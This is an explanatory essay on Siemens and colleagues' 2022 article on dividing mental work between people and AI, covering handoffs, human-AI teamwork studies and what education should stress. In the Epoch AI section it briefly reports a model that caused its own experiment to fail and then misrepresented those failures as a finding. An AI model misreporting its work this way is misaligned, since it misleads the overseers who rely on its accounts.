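# "Human and Artificial Cognition" (2022) by George Siemens and co-authors

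## The article, its authors and the question it asks

*Human and artificial cognition* (2022) is an academic article on how people and artificial intelligence (AI) should divide mental work between them. Its authors are George Siemens, Fernando Marmolejo-Ramos, Florence Gabriel, Kelsey Medeiros, Rebecca Marrone, Srecko Joksimovic and Maarten de Laat. It appeared in volume 3 of the journal *Computers and Education: Artificial Intelligence*, as article 100107. In the article's abstract, the authors treat people and machines as separate cognitive systems with different strengths. They ask which mental tasks people should pass to machines, which they should keep, and how to combine the results.

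The abstract describes a conceptual analysis and reports no experiment. The authors begin with the tasks that humans and artificial systems each handle well, and use that comparison to evaluate models of how the two interact. They offer the result as groundwork for other researchers to develop and test hypotheses.

This account is based on the abstract, works that cite the article and the authors' other writing, not on the full text. The abstract shows what the authors were asking and how they meant to approach it, but in it they name no particular model of interaction and assign no particular task to humans or AI. Their other writing is useful for understanding what they had in mind, though it is an imperfect guide because much of it is by Siemens alone.

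### The authors

Siemens is a Canadian researcher who studies education and technology. When the article appeared, he co-directed a University of South Australia research centre, the Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning (C3L). He is best known for connectivism, a theory of learning that he set out in 2004. According to this theory, knowledge is a network, and people learn by making connections within it and recognising patterns. Some of the knowledge can exist outside any one person's head, for example in an organisation or a database.

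In *Moving beyond "Happy, but not hopeful"*, a talk at a Dublin conference on online learning, Siemens (2019) described how one interest led him to the next. In the late 1990s he taught at a Winnipeg college that had moved its whole programme onto laptops. His students began messaging one another and downloading music, while the teachers moved their overhead slides into PowerPoint and changed little else. He started blogging, and the theory of connectivism grew out of his blog. Academics resisted the theory, so in 2008 he and the Canadian philosopher Stephen Downes ran an open online course at the University of Manitoba to let people experience networked learning rather than hear it explained. It was one of the first massive open online courses, or MOOCs.

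The students on these courses generated data as they worked. In 2010 Siemens wrote to colleagues around the world to propose a conference on using such data to understand learning, and the field now called learning analytics developed from there. AI was a natural next subject for him. Connectivism already allowed for knowledge held outside the person, and by 2019 Siemens expected artificial agents to join people's learning networks as participants.

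Most of the co-authors worked with Siemens at C3L, whose *Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists projects that give a fair idea of their fields. Gabriel and Marrone led research on mathematics anxiety, the tension or helplessness some students feel when facing mathematics. Marmolejo-Ramos studied anxiety about statistics and whether people's understanding of statistics affects how much they trust algorithms. Joksimovic worked on learning analytics and on the data systems that AI tools for education need. De Laat studied what teachers in Singapore learn from one another in professional networks. Medeiros, of the University of Nebraska Omaha, was a partner in the project on trust in algorithms, but the report doesn't state a field for Medeiros.

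Siemens and his co-authors are mainly education researchers and psychologists, and Joksimovic is the closest to engineering. This may help explain why the article approaches AI through the tasks it performs for people rather than the design of the machines.

### Setting the forecasts aside

The abstract opens by noting that predictions of when machines will match or overtake people at general cognitive activities range "from years to decades to never". Siemens and colleagues do not choose between these predictions. They argue that, for researchers in education, the distant future of AI is provocative but secondary, because AI is already present in daily life and often shapes, behind the scenes, the information people come across. For instance, a student searching for essay material sees whatever a ranking system has put at the top. The authors want to study how such systems affect learning,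 sensemaking and decision making now.

This is an argument about priorities, and nothing in the abstract implies that the forecasts are wrong. In the Dublin talk, Siemens was much harsher about prediction in general. He told his audience that conference speakers who get the future of education right do so by luck, and reminded them of the forecast that half of all universities would close. He added that nobody has to accept a single future for AI as inevitable.

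In the same talk, however, Siemens suggested that human pre-eminence in cognition "may be short lived". Three years later he took a similar position in *Not everything we call AI is actually 'artificial intelligence'* (2022), an essay that the news site Route Fifty republished from The Conversation. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, a system that functions as humans do, did not yet exist, and that most AI worked only in the area it was trained for. But he expected rapid progress to continue in areas that people had once thought belonged to human cognition alone.

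Siemens and his co-authors leave the forecasts aside, so they can address their question without first settling a dispute that nobody could settle in 2022. The pace of progress still matters, because which tasks people handle best depends partly on what machines can do at the time. Any division of work may therefore need redrawing a few years later.

### The main terms

In the abstract, the authors explain only one of their terms, the functional view, which they describe as a matter of "discrete tasks". The other definitions here follow ordinary usage and the authors' other writing. A bank checking card payments for fraud can illustrate all of these terms.

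**Human cognition** is people's mental activity, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and creating. A bank employee uses it when they remember that a customer often travels and reason that a purchase abroad is probably genuine.

Siemens and his colleagues use **artificial cognition** to mean comparable activities carried out by a machine. The bank's software, for example, has learned from a great many past payments and picks out one that does not fit the pattern. They preferred this term to "AI" because, as Siemens complained in the Dublin talk, people use "AI" as though everyone knew what it meant, but often misunderstand it or promise too much for it. Talking about cognition also let him describe humans and machines in the same terms.

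Someone who takes the **functional view** compares people and machines task by task. They might ask whether the employee or the software is quicker to find an odd payment among thousands, and which is better at calming a worried customer on the telephone. What the software is made of does not matter for this comparison, nor does whether it experiences anything.

A **handoff** is the point where a machine's output becomes a person's input, or a person's output becomes a machine's input. The software raises an alert and the employee takes it up. If the employee marks the alert as a false alarm, the software uses that correction the next time it learns. The authors allow for both directions in the abstract. They also write about **coordination**, the arrangements for who does which task, when work passes from one to the other, and how someone checks and combines the results. A bank might let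 its software block a card for an hour but require a person to cancel the card.

**Sensemaking** means connecting pieces of information into a coherent account of a situation. The employee sees the alert, a plane ticket bought the week before and a hotel deposit, and concludes that the customer is on holiday. Siemens wrote his 2011 doctoral thesis on sensemaking in online information environments. He distinguished it from learning in *Dehumanizing, Robots Breaking Fingers, Mozilla* (2022), an issue of his newsletter *Sensemaking, AI, and Learning* (SAIL). He proposed that learning is largely about acquiring information that increases what a person can do in future, as when a child learns the alphabet, while sensemaking is about how the pieces fit together. A person can make sense of a situation without having mastered every piece.

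Siemens illustrated the distinction between learning and sensemaking with the start of the covid pandemic. Scientists were learning about the virus and how it spread, while everyone else was trying to work out what the findings meant for the economy or for teaching online. Siemens called the distinction subtle, and his example supports this, since the sensemaking built on what the scientists learned.

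### Where the question came from

Siemens raised an early version of the article's question in his Dublin talk. He expected AI to take over particular mental processes rather than replace human functions entirely, and he sorted cognition into three broad kinds to show which processes he meant. He said somebody would then have to break knowledge work into tasks, assign each to a person or a machine, and design the "points of handoff between human and machine". He presented this as a job for course designers, alongside a wider argument about what learning would become. He also said that he and his colleagues at C3L were struggling to identify which attributes would remain uniquely human.

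Those colleagues already had a project under way with the same name as the later article. Its description in C3L's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) matches the 2022 abstract almost word for word in places, including the line about forecasts and the phrase "handed off to the machine". The article's aim was more modest, however. In 2019 the group planned to deliver testable hypotheses itself and hoped to advise educators, policy makers and business leaders. By 2022 the authors offered a basis on which future researchers could develop hypotheses, and they addressed their conclusions to researchers. The 2019 description covers only which tasks to hand over and which to keep, while the abstract also covers the problem of integrating human and artificial cognition when outputs pass between them.

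In January 2020, between the two texts, C3L held a week-long congress on human and artificial cognition at the University of South Australia. Siemens led it, and Medeiros was one of the invited speakers. Specialists in cognition, education and computer science discussed what to automate and which skills would remain human. In its report for that year, C3L explained that it held the event because doctors making decisions, military personnel coping with too much information and banks looking for fraud all raise the question of how people and machines should work together, and answering it takes theories that researchers can test. C3L had expected the congress to lead to a series of articles later in 2020. The shared wording firmly links the 2022 article to the project, but it is less certain whether the article was part of that planned series.

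Siemens started the SAIL newsletter in the same year. In the first issue, *Ethics, Dangers of AI, Brains and AI*, sent on 26 October 2020, he said he was interested in where the roles of humans and machines overlap. He also wrote that people could quickly apply something they had just learned in very different settings, whereas the AI of the time needed enormous amounts of data even to do well in one narrow area. The SAIL archive lists two more issues that autumn and then nothing until 30 May 2022. In the issue of 1 August 2022, Siemens wrote that people had "barely started articulating interaction models", by which he meant accounts of how human and artificial cognition influence one another. He and his co-authors set out to evaluate such models in the article.

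### An article from before the chatbots

ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of November 2022. "Human and Artificial Cognition" appeared in that year's volume, so it must have been largely or wholly written by then, and some of its wording goes back to 2019. In the Route Fifty essay, published that December, Siemens wrote that AI had moved out of research laboratories and onto the general public's desktops and phones, where a well-worded request could produce an essay or a poem. On 27 December, in the newsletter issue *AI & Learning* (2022), he remarked that ChatGPT had absorbed all the available media attention.

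Siemens and his co-authors framed their question before most people had any experience of handing tasks to a chatbot. The AI described in their abstract mostly works out of sight, selecting what people see. A chatbot user decides to hand over a task, reads the result and then decides what to do with it, perhaps dozens of times a day. The question fits that situation at least as well as the one they were writing about.

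## How the article compares people and machines and divides work between them

In their abstract, Siemens and colleagues start from human and artificial cognition as two separate systems, compare them task by task, assign the tasks, and only then ask how to integrate the results. Comparing people and machines only in general would show which is better overall, but not how to divide the work between them.

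In its abstract, "Human and Artificial Cognition" refers both to activities "best handled by humans" and to those that "should remain the domain of human performance". These may differ, so comparing how well people and machines do a task may not be enough to decide who should do it. For example, a program might mark essays as accurately as a teacher does, but a school might still want the teacher to read them to get to know the class. The article's stated aim is to find the "optimal" relationship, but the abstract does not explain whether that means the fastest, the most accurate or the best for the people involved.

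### Three levels of cognition

In a 2019 talk in Dublin, Siemens roughly outlined the tasks by dividing cognition into three levels. The article's abstract doesn't mention these levels, and he may have changed or dropped them by 2022.

The sensory level covers sight, sound, taste and smell, which bring information into the brain. Cognitive processes include working with a concept in short-term memory and moving it into long-term memory. Integrated cognition is creativity, meaning the use of an understanding of concepts to produce something new.

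"Human and Artificial Cognition" says that machines can already outperform people at a range of sensory and basic cognitive processes. They recognise cancerous tissue more accurately than many doctors, beat experts at the most complicated strategy games and find patterns in large collections of research papers that researchers had been unable to see. The article does not say that machines outperform people at integrated cognition, but it does not promise that creativity will remain a human strength either. It suggests only that the human advantage "may rest in culture", where people store their most important knowledge.

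These levels are too broad for assigning work. Someone choosing papers for a literature review has to read the words, keep the selection criteria in mind and decide whether an unusual study fits them, so a single job draws on all three levels. This is a good reason to compare people and machines on smaller tasks, as "Human and Artificial Cognition" proposes in its abstract.

### A worked example: screening papers

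Dividing tasks sensibly between people and machines can still leave the hardest decisions unresolved. In an invented example, a research team has 200 abstracts to sort, 36 of which are relevant to its question. A machine reads all 200 and flags 40 for a person to check.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the machine | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rejected by the machine | 6 | 154 | 160 |
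| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The person reads the 40 papers the machine flagged and removes the 10 that do not belong, leaving 30 relevant papers. Six other relevant papers are missing from the final list, but the person cannot notice this because they never see the papers the machine rejected.

The team could also ask the person to read 40 of the 160 rejected papers, chosen at random. This would double the person's reading, and the sample would contain an average of 40 × 6/160 = 1.5 of the six missing papers. About one sample in six would contain none of them. The sample is more useful for warning the team that relevant papers have been rejected. If the person finds two in this quarter of the rejected pile, there are probably around eight in the whole pile. To be certain of finding all six, the person would have to read every rejected paper, and the machine would have saved no reading.

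The team could also set the machine to flag more papers, or have it rank the rejected ones so that the person reads the 40 that came closest to being flagged. Ranking works well only if the papers the machine wrongly rejected are near the top of that ranking. The consequences of missing a paper matter too, since missing six may be tolerable in a student essay but unacceptable in a review of a drug's side effects.

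In every version, the machine screens and the person checks. Only the coordination between them changes, so Siemens and colleagues were right to treat coordination as a separate problem.

### Are people and machines separate systems?

The article's method starts from the premise that human and artificial cognition are separate and have different strengths. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues had argued for this a year earlier in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote that the human brain developed over an immense period to perceive, move and survive, while deliberate reasoning came very late and remains limited. People can hold little in working memory, cannot do two demanding mental tasks at once and forget much of what they learn. Because digital machines differ from people in make-up and abilities, Korteling and colleagues saw more promise in using them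 to compensate for human limits than in building imitations of people.

Tremblay, Marois and colleagues challenge this picture in *Shared Minds* (2026). They reviewed 363 articles and compared people and AI on six functions: learning, pattern recognition, visual perception, handling several demands at once, memory, and reasoning. They found parallels in all six. For example, both people and machines learn from feedback, reconstruct memories imperfectly and show biases in their decisions. They argue that critics who dismiss AI as mere pattern matching often idealise how people think.

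Siemens and his co-authors selectively review a large literature, and they state at the outset that they want to support the case that human and artificial cognition are very much alike. Even so, they accept that people and machines differ in embodiment, intentionality and subjective experience. They also report differences in performance within the functions they compare. For instance, AI learns better at scale, and people are better at abstraction.

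A defender of the functional view can therefore accept most of the parallels, because even when two employees have the same kind of brain, their manager divides the work according to what each does well. The parallels do cause trouble for checking. Suppose the screening machine rejected the six papers because they used unfamiliar vocabulary, and the person tends to pass over such papers for the same reason. Having that person read the rejected pile would then achieve very little. Checking works only if the person and the machine make different mistakes, which is a stronger requirement than having different strengths.

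Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, object to the separation itself. Their Augmented Cognition Framework is a revision of a well-known classification of learning objectives. They draw on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which objects outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Ayodele and colleagues hold that a person and an AI system form one cognitive unit under four conditions:

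- The AI is reliably available, and the person routinely turns to it.
- The person builds its outputs into their own reasoning without checking everything independently.
- The person normally believes those outputs, much as they believe their own memory.
- The person and the AI each adapt to the other.

Ayodele and colleagues argue that once these conditions hold, asking whether the person or the AI had a thought is as arbitrary as asking which part of the brain had it. They conclude that researchers should study the coupled system.

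The screening example shows the risk in this. A team that trusted the machine's rejections as it trusts its own memory would have little reason to look through the 160 papers. To find the missing six, somebody has to ask which part of the system made the mistake. Ayodele and colleagues leave room for this question. They keep an individual mode, in which the person works unaided, and argue that working well with AI usually depends on it. They also add a skill called orchestration, which requires telling the person and the machine apart, since it includes deciding when to use the AI, judging how far to trust it and noticing when one's own abilities are slipping.

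They are right that a pair can behave in ways nobody would predict from testing its members alone, for instance when a person sees the machine's answer and stops looking for a better one. The functional view needs to account for this, and the best way is to test the person, the machine and the pair on each task. This is still a comparison by task and requires no theory of where thinking takes place, but it makes the separation a working method rather than a claim about the nature of minds. The abstract fits this reading, since Siemens and co-authors say there that they "treat" human and artificial cognition as separate systems.

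### Can a list of human strengths last?

Comparisons of human and machine strengths can go out of date. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and produce an infinite speed at a point, which was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026). A hundred of them began with the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and the agents had found blowups there after roughly 50 hours. The effort then moved on to Navier–Stokes. A program called Lean checked every step of the proof.

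Producing a new proof of this kind surely counts as what Siemens called integrated cognition. Anyone who reserved that level for people in 2019 would have had to revise the list by 2026.

People had a large part in the work. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The general approach, which gives the fluid a smooth push from outside, came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been applying the same approach to the Euler equations, and Buckmaster has questioned how OpenAI came to use it. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before it was made public.

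In this episode, people chose the problem and supplied the idea, and machines carried it out. That isn't enough to support a new list dividing work the same way, because machines might also have been able to do the people's part. Whether it makes sense to use a machine for a task depends on cost as well as ability. OpenAI said that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

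Tests on more ordinary work give a very different impression. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a trial of six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which Epoch graded each output on the points it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models in October averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. One model set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned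 no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

AI settled a great mathematical problem but misread its own experiment, perhaps partly because a program can check a proof, while nothing comparable can check whether a researcher has understood what a result means. But ease of checking doesn't fully explain the difference. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Success was easy to measure, but the models achieved at most 15% of the human researchers' improvement. They had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, far less than the Navier–Stokes agents, so the two cases are hard to compare directly.

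The boundary is also moving within single jobs, so "making charts" is too broad a category to list as a human or machine strength. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because one model could now usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. But when they asked a model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered one, while a human designer made a clean one.

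The remaining gaps are also becoming harder to name. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observed that the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts. Another difficulty, which Korteling and colleagues pointed out in 2021, is that people tend to redefine "real" intelligence as whatever only humans can still do as AI advances. A list of human abilities based on that definition can never be wrong, and it doesn't help in planning next year's work.

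A fixed list of human strengths therefore seems unlikely to stay accurate. The task-by-task method can remain useful as long as researchers record the date of each comparison and repeat it when the machines change.

### Do people and AI do better together?

If people and machines have different strengths, a pair should do better than either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early test of this idea. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

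On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

Much depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

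| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

"Human and Artificial Cognition" suggests that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are weak at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision.

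The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier analysis, and found the same pattern. Pairs of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual results. Although 0.35 is larger than the 2024 figure, the margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that teamwork has got worse.

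AutoAnalysis is also a real example of the screening problem. AI agents examined 15,495 records and kept 2,403 for a full reading. A second AI system rechecked a random sample of 30 screening decisions and agreed with 90% of them. If one in every hundred rejected records had been suitable, about 130 papers would be missing, and a sample of 30 would usually contain none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their checks were small and that larger independent checks are needed to estimate how many studies the agents missed.

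People do seem to achieve more with a machine's help when the machine is better. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with either an older or a newer model on speeding up a piece of software. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and everyone worked with a model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the newer model would have done as well alone.

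The experiments most relevant to Siemens and colleagues' proposal are those in which people and AI took different parts of a task. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments in the analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average result was positive, but could easily have been due to chance because there were so few of them. By 2026 the evidence was somewhat better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better when they divided the labour, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performed better alone. They describe this finding as exploratory because the experiments with divided labour may have differed from the rest in other ways.

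Dividing the work well also means knowing when to call on a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The questions included ones on general knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. The AI alone answered 68.9% of them correctly, while the participants' majority answer was correct for 49.9%. A system that passed questions to people when the AI's confidence was low reached 69.3%.

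That is a gain of less than half a percentage point. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect handoffs would have raised the total to at most about 78%. The system fell far short of that because the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

Xu and colleagues then tried splitting up the questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI broke each question into smaller parts, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the AI put together a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on a set of very difficult academic questions, though there were few questions. Accuracy did not improve on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI divided up a conversation's subject matter, when the task was to judge whether a speaker was being deceptive. If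 they are right, breaking some mental work into discrete tasks loses what matters about it, and a functional comparison of those tasks would not reveal the loss.

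## What education should emphasise as machines take on more mental work

In the abstract of "Human and Artificial Cognition", Siemens and colleagues ask which mental activities should stay with people, but they do not say what schools or universities should teach. Their recommendations on teaching appear in other work: Siemens's 2019 Dublin talk, his newsletter, and a 2022 paper that he, Marrone and de Laat wrote with eight other researchers.

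### The argument of the 2019 talk

In Dublin, Siemens complained that the word "learning" covers too much, since people use it both for hearing that a friend is pregnant and for mastering calculus. He compared this to having only the word "food" for garlic and chocolate. He wanted more precise terms before people started sharing the work with machines.

Siemens then argued that people learn constantly, whether or not anyone teaches them, and that they build institutions to pass knowledge on. These institutions, such as encyclopaedias, schools and universities, reflect the information technology of their time. The internet, he said, produced far more information than they could hand to the next generation, so people turned to data analysis. In his view, AI goes a step further because it overlaps with human thinking, and it already outperforms people at many learning tasks. Machines also don't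 have to be taught everything again with each new generation. He concluded that society was entering a "post-learning era", in which technology does traditional learning better than people do and existing institutions are inadequate.

Siemens therefore thought education should put sensemaking and meaning-making ahead of acquiring information. He added a second aim, "beingness", a concept he admitted was fuzzy, which refers roughly to who a student becomes. Trainee doctors learn a great deal of medicine, but he thought it more important that they become doctors. He described education as "more ontological than epistemological", meaning it has more to do with what people are than with what they know. He wanted young people to gain, among other things, cultural values, a sense of agency and some optimism about the future.

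Siemens still saw a need for teachers. Students who explore online information on their own often end up with pieces of knowledge that don't fit together, and somebody has to question them about that knowledge. He mentioned *A Private Universe*, a film in which Harvard graduates incorrectly explain why there are seasons.

### Do people need to know less?

An early step in the argument is weak. A large amount of new information makes it harder to choose what to teach in a chemistry course, but it does not by itself make the course obsolete, because no student was ever supposed to learn everything that society knows.

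The more important inference, that people need a skill less if machines are better at it, holds when only the result matters. Hardly anyone now needs to work out square roots by hand, because a calculator is quicker and almost never wrong. But the inference fails when people can't use the result without the knowledge.

Siemens's example of the seasons illustrates this. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why summer is warm, and it wrongly answers that the Earth is closer to the Sun then. A student who already believes this will be convinced, but one who remembers that Australia has winter while Canada has summer can reject the answer, even if they can't explain how the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. Judging an answer can therefore take less knowledge than producing one, but it still takes some, and nobody can predict which facts will be useful.

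Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at one German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 participants each time. By the last round, almost all used AI every day. Their accuracy on four mathematical problems ranged from 95% on a simple percentage to 48% on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. On that problem, their confidence that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. They were also less confident that they could prove the answer than that it was correct. The study had no comparison group, so AI may not have caused the overconfidence, but it does show people relying on answers they were poorly placed to check.

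### What Siemens has said since

In the 4 November 2023 issue of the SAIL newsletter, *Broadening Learning, ELAI, Safetey, Regulation*, Siemens wrote that he expected knowing things to matter less and less as AI improved, though he was not claiming that people "don't need to learn core concepts and skills". He complained that grades mostly reflect material that students have long been able to find on Google and that AI can increasingly handle. He wanted universities to give more attention to students' wellness, emotions and social engagement, and to metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking.

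This is easier to defend than the idea of a post-learning era. But it doesn't specify which concepts are core, and Siemens and a more traditional teacher would probably disagree about that.

By 2025 Siemens was using the phrase "cognitive escalation". In SAIL's *Students, Life Coach, Agents* (2025), he argued that because AI can do many separate knowledge tasks, such as steps in coding or business analysis, people will have to move on to higher-level work. Universities would then focus less on teaching students certain things and more on teaching them "to be certain types of ways". On 2 May, in SAIL's *Transmutation, Assessment, Robots* (2025), he named sensemaking, meaning making and wayfinding (finding a route through unfamiliar information) as the future foundation of being knowledgeable. He conceded that the elements of all three were "yet to be defined", which makes it very hard to write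 a syllabus for them. At the end of May, in SAIL's *Jobs. Beingness* (2025), he called traditional learning much less relevant than it had been even a few years before.

Siemens has since become chief AI and innovation officer at Southern New Hampshire University. In a podcast interview with Alex Sarlin, *What Should Universities Teach When AI Knows Everything?*, he described one view that students who leave their thinking to AI are guilty of "cognitive surrender", and another that AI could give people a new relationship with knowledge and make them more capable. He was more interested in the second, though he expected the two to coexist for now. He wants graduates to leave with a "second brain", an organised store of their own notes and work that AI agents can use on their behalf. He would judge a degree by whether the graduate had a better income, a promotion or a changed life five years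 later.

Siemens also told Sarlin about a course he had run for the university's leaders. At the end he asked one group whether they would be disappointed if he took their AI model away, and they said emphatically that they would. He took this as a sign of success, because they were doing bigger things with the AI's help. Their answer is good evidence that they found the AI useful, but they might have given it whether they had learned a lot or merely become dependent on the AI.

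### From AI skills to a wider set of abilities

Siemens and two of his co-authors also worked with eight other researchers on *Rethinking the entwinement between artificial intelligence and human learning* (Markauskaite, Marrone and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in the same journal volume as "Human and Artificial Cognition". The 11 researchers considered what abilities people need in a world with AI. Over about three months, they answered a set of questions, at first without reading one another's replies, and then discussed the answers in writing. The paper collects their informed opinions, and they do not claim that their findings apply generally.

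Markauskaite and colleagues started from existing work on AI literacy, which covers what AI is, how it works and how to use it critically. They thought this was too narrow. Cooperation, creativity and solving complex problems mattered long before AI, but may take a different form when people share the work with machines. They acknowledged the risk of concluding that people need the same abilities as always. They therefore considered technology, thinking, social interaction and values together, as an ecology in which each affects the others.

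Siemens's contribution is closer to the article's method than to this broad conclusion. He again wanted researchers to assign specific mental tasks to a person or an AI, and he listed four abilities that people will need:

- understanding what an AI's output is based on, how reliable it is and where it might be wrong
- bringing that output into human decisions
- recognising bias and other ethical problems in it
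- moving their own work towards creativity and sensemaking, where he thought AI was weaker

If people need routine knowledge to spot a machine's mistakes, they cannot stop learning it altogether. Siemens doubted that existing research methods could accurately measure complex abilities such as critical thinking, so it would be hard to tell whether a course had taught them.

Marrone argued for keeping some tasks human, regardless of who does them better, because their value can lie in doing them. A five-year-old who works out a new way to tie their shoes has been creative, even though millions of people can already tie shoes. An AI could supply a better method, but the child would miss the discovery, which was the point. Similarly, a 14-year-old may need to write an essay on *Macbeth* even though nobody needs another one.

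Co-author Oleksandra Poquet used a 1991 distinction between effects *with* a technology and effects *of* it. The first are what a person achieves while using the technology, such as writing faster with autocorrect, and the second are the lasting changes in that person's mind, such as forgetting how to spell. Poquet wanted people to be free to choose which kind mattered to them at a given moment, and warned that employers looking for quick returns may care only about the first.

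### A hypothesis that could fail

Siemens and his co-authors left it to future researchers to develop hypotheses. With Poquet's distinction, their question about which tasks to hand over can become a hypothesis about cognitive offloading, although they did not propose this one themselves:

*If students let an AI do the mental step that an exercise is meant to train, they will do better on the exercise but worse on a later unaided test than students who did that step themselves. If they hand over only other steps, their later results will not suffer.*

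In a history essay meant to teach argument, for example, students could safely leave the spelling to a machine but should build the argument themselves. In a spelling lesson, it would be the other way round.

The first part would be doubtful if students who let an AI build their arguments could argue just as well without it a week or more later. The second part would be doubtful if letting it handle their spelling harmed their arguments as much as letting it build them. A fair test needs new questions, so that students cannot repeat remembered answers. It also needs a delay, because someone may do badly at first after losing a tool, for reasons that soon pass.

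### Performance with AI and learning without it

In an experiment published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with AI did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the unaided exam. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version of the AI that gave guidance but left more of the work to students largely prevented this harm. These results fit both parts of the hypothesis.

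*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with access to GPT-5. The AI had the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74%. The AI group also skipped almost twice as many.

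Some of that gap may have come from the way Liu and colleagues selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three with the AI's help. In the second experiment they selected participants with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipped problems was too small to rule out chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% right and the others 89%.

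How people used the AI seems to have affected how well they did later. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use it, and less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect would last until the next day.

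In another study, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the gap in recall did last for two days. Students with AI scored higher on the task, at 0.89 out of 1 against 0.69 for those without it, but lower on a quiz straight afterwards, at 0.41 against 0.53. After 48 hours the quiz scores were 0.39 and 0.52. The AI group had learned less to begin with and did not forget any faster.

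The most important opposing result comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the sessions, chosen at random. All the students then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

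Students who had been allowed to use AI scored about 64% on the first test, compared with 56% for the others. A week later they were still ahead, 54% to 50%, and they also wrote better essays without AI. So using AI for mental work does not always reduce learning, even when that learning is tested later.

This does not contradict the hypothesis, because most of the students who used AI did not ask it to write the whole essay. They most commonly used it to explain concepts, and students with access spent slightly more time reading and searching and slightly less writing. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but had no advantage in the essays they wrote unaided a week later. The study's percentages imply that there were only about seven of these students, so this part of the evidence is weak. Contractor and Reyes also fixed the time available, whereas a student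 at home might use AI to finish early and go out.

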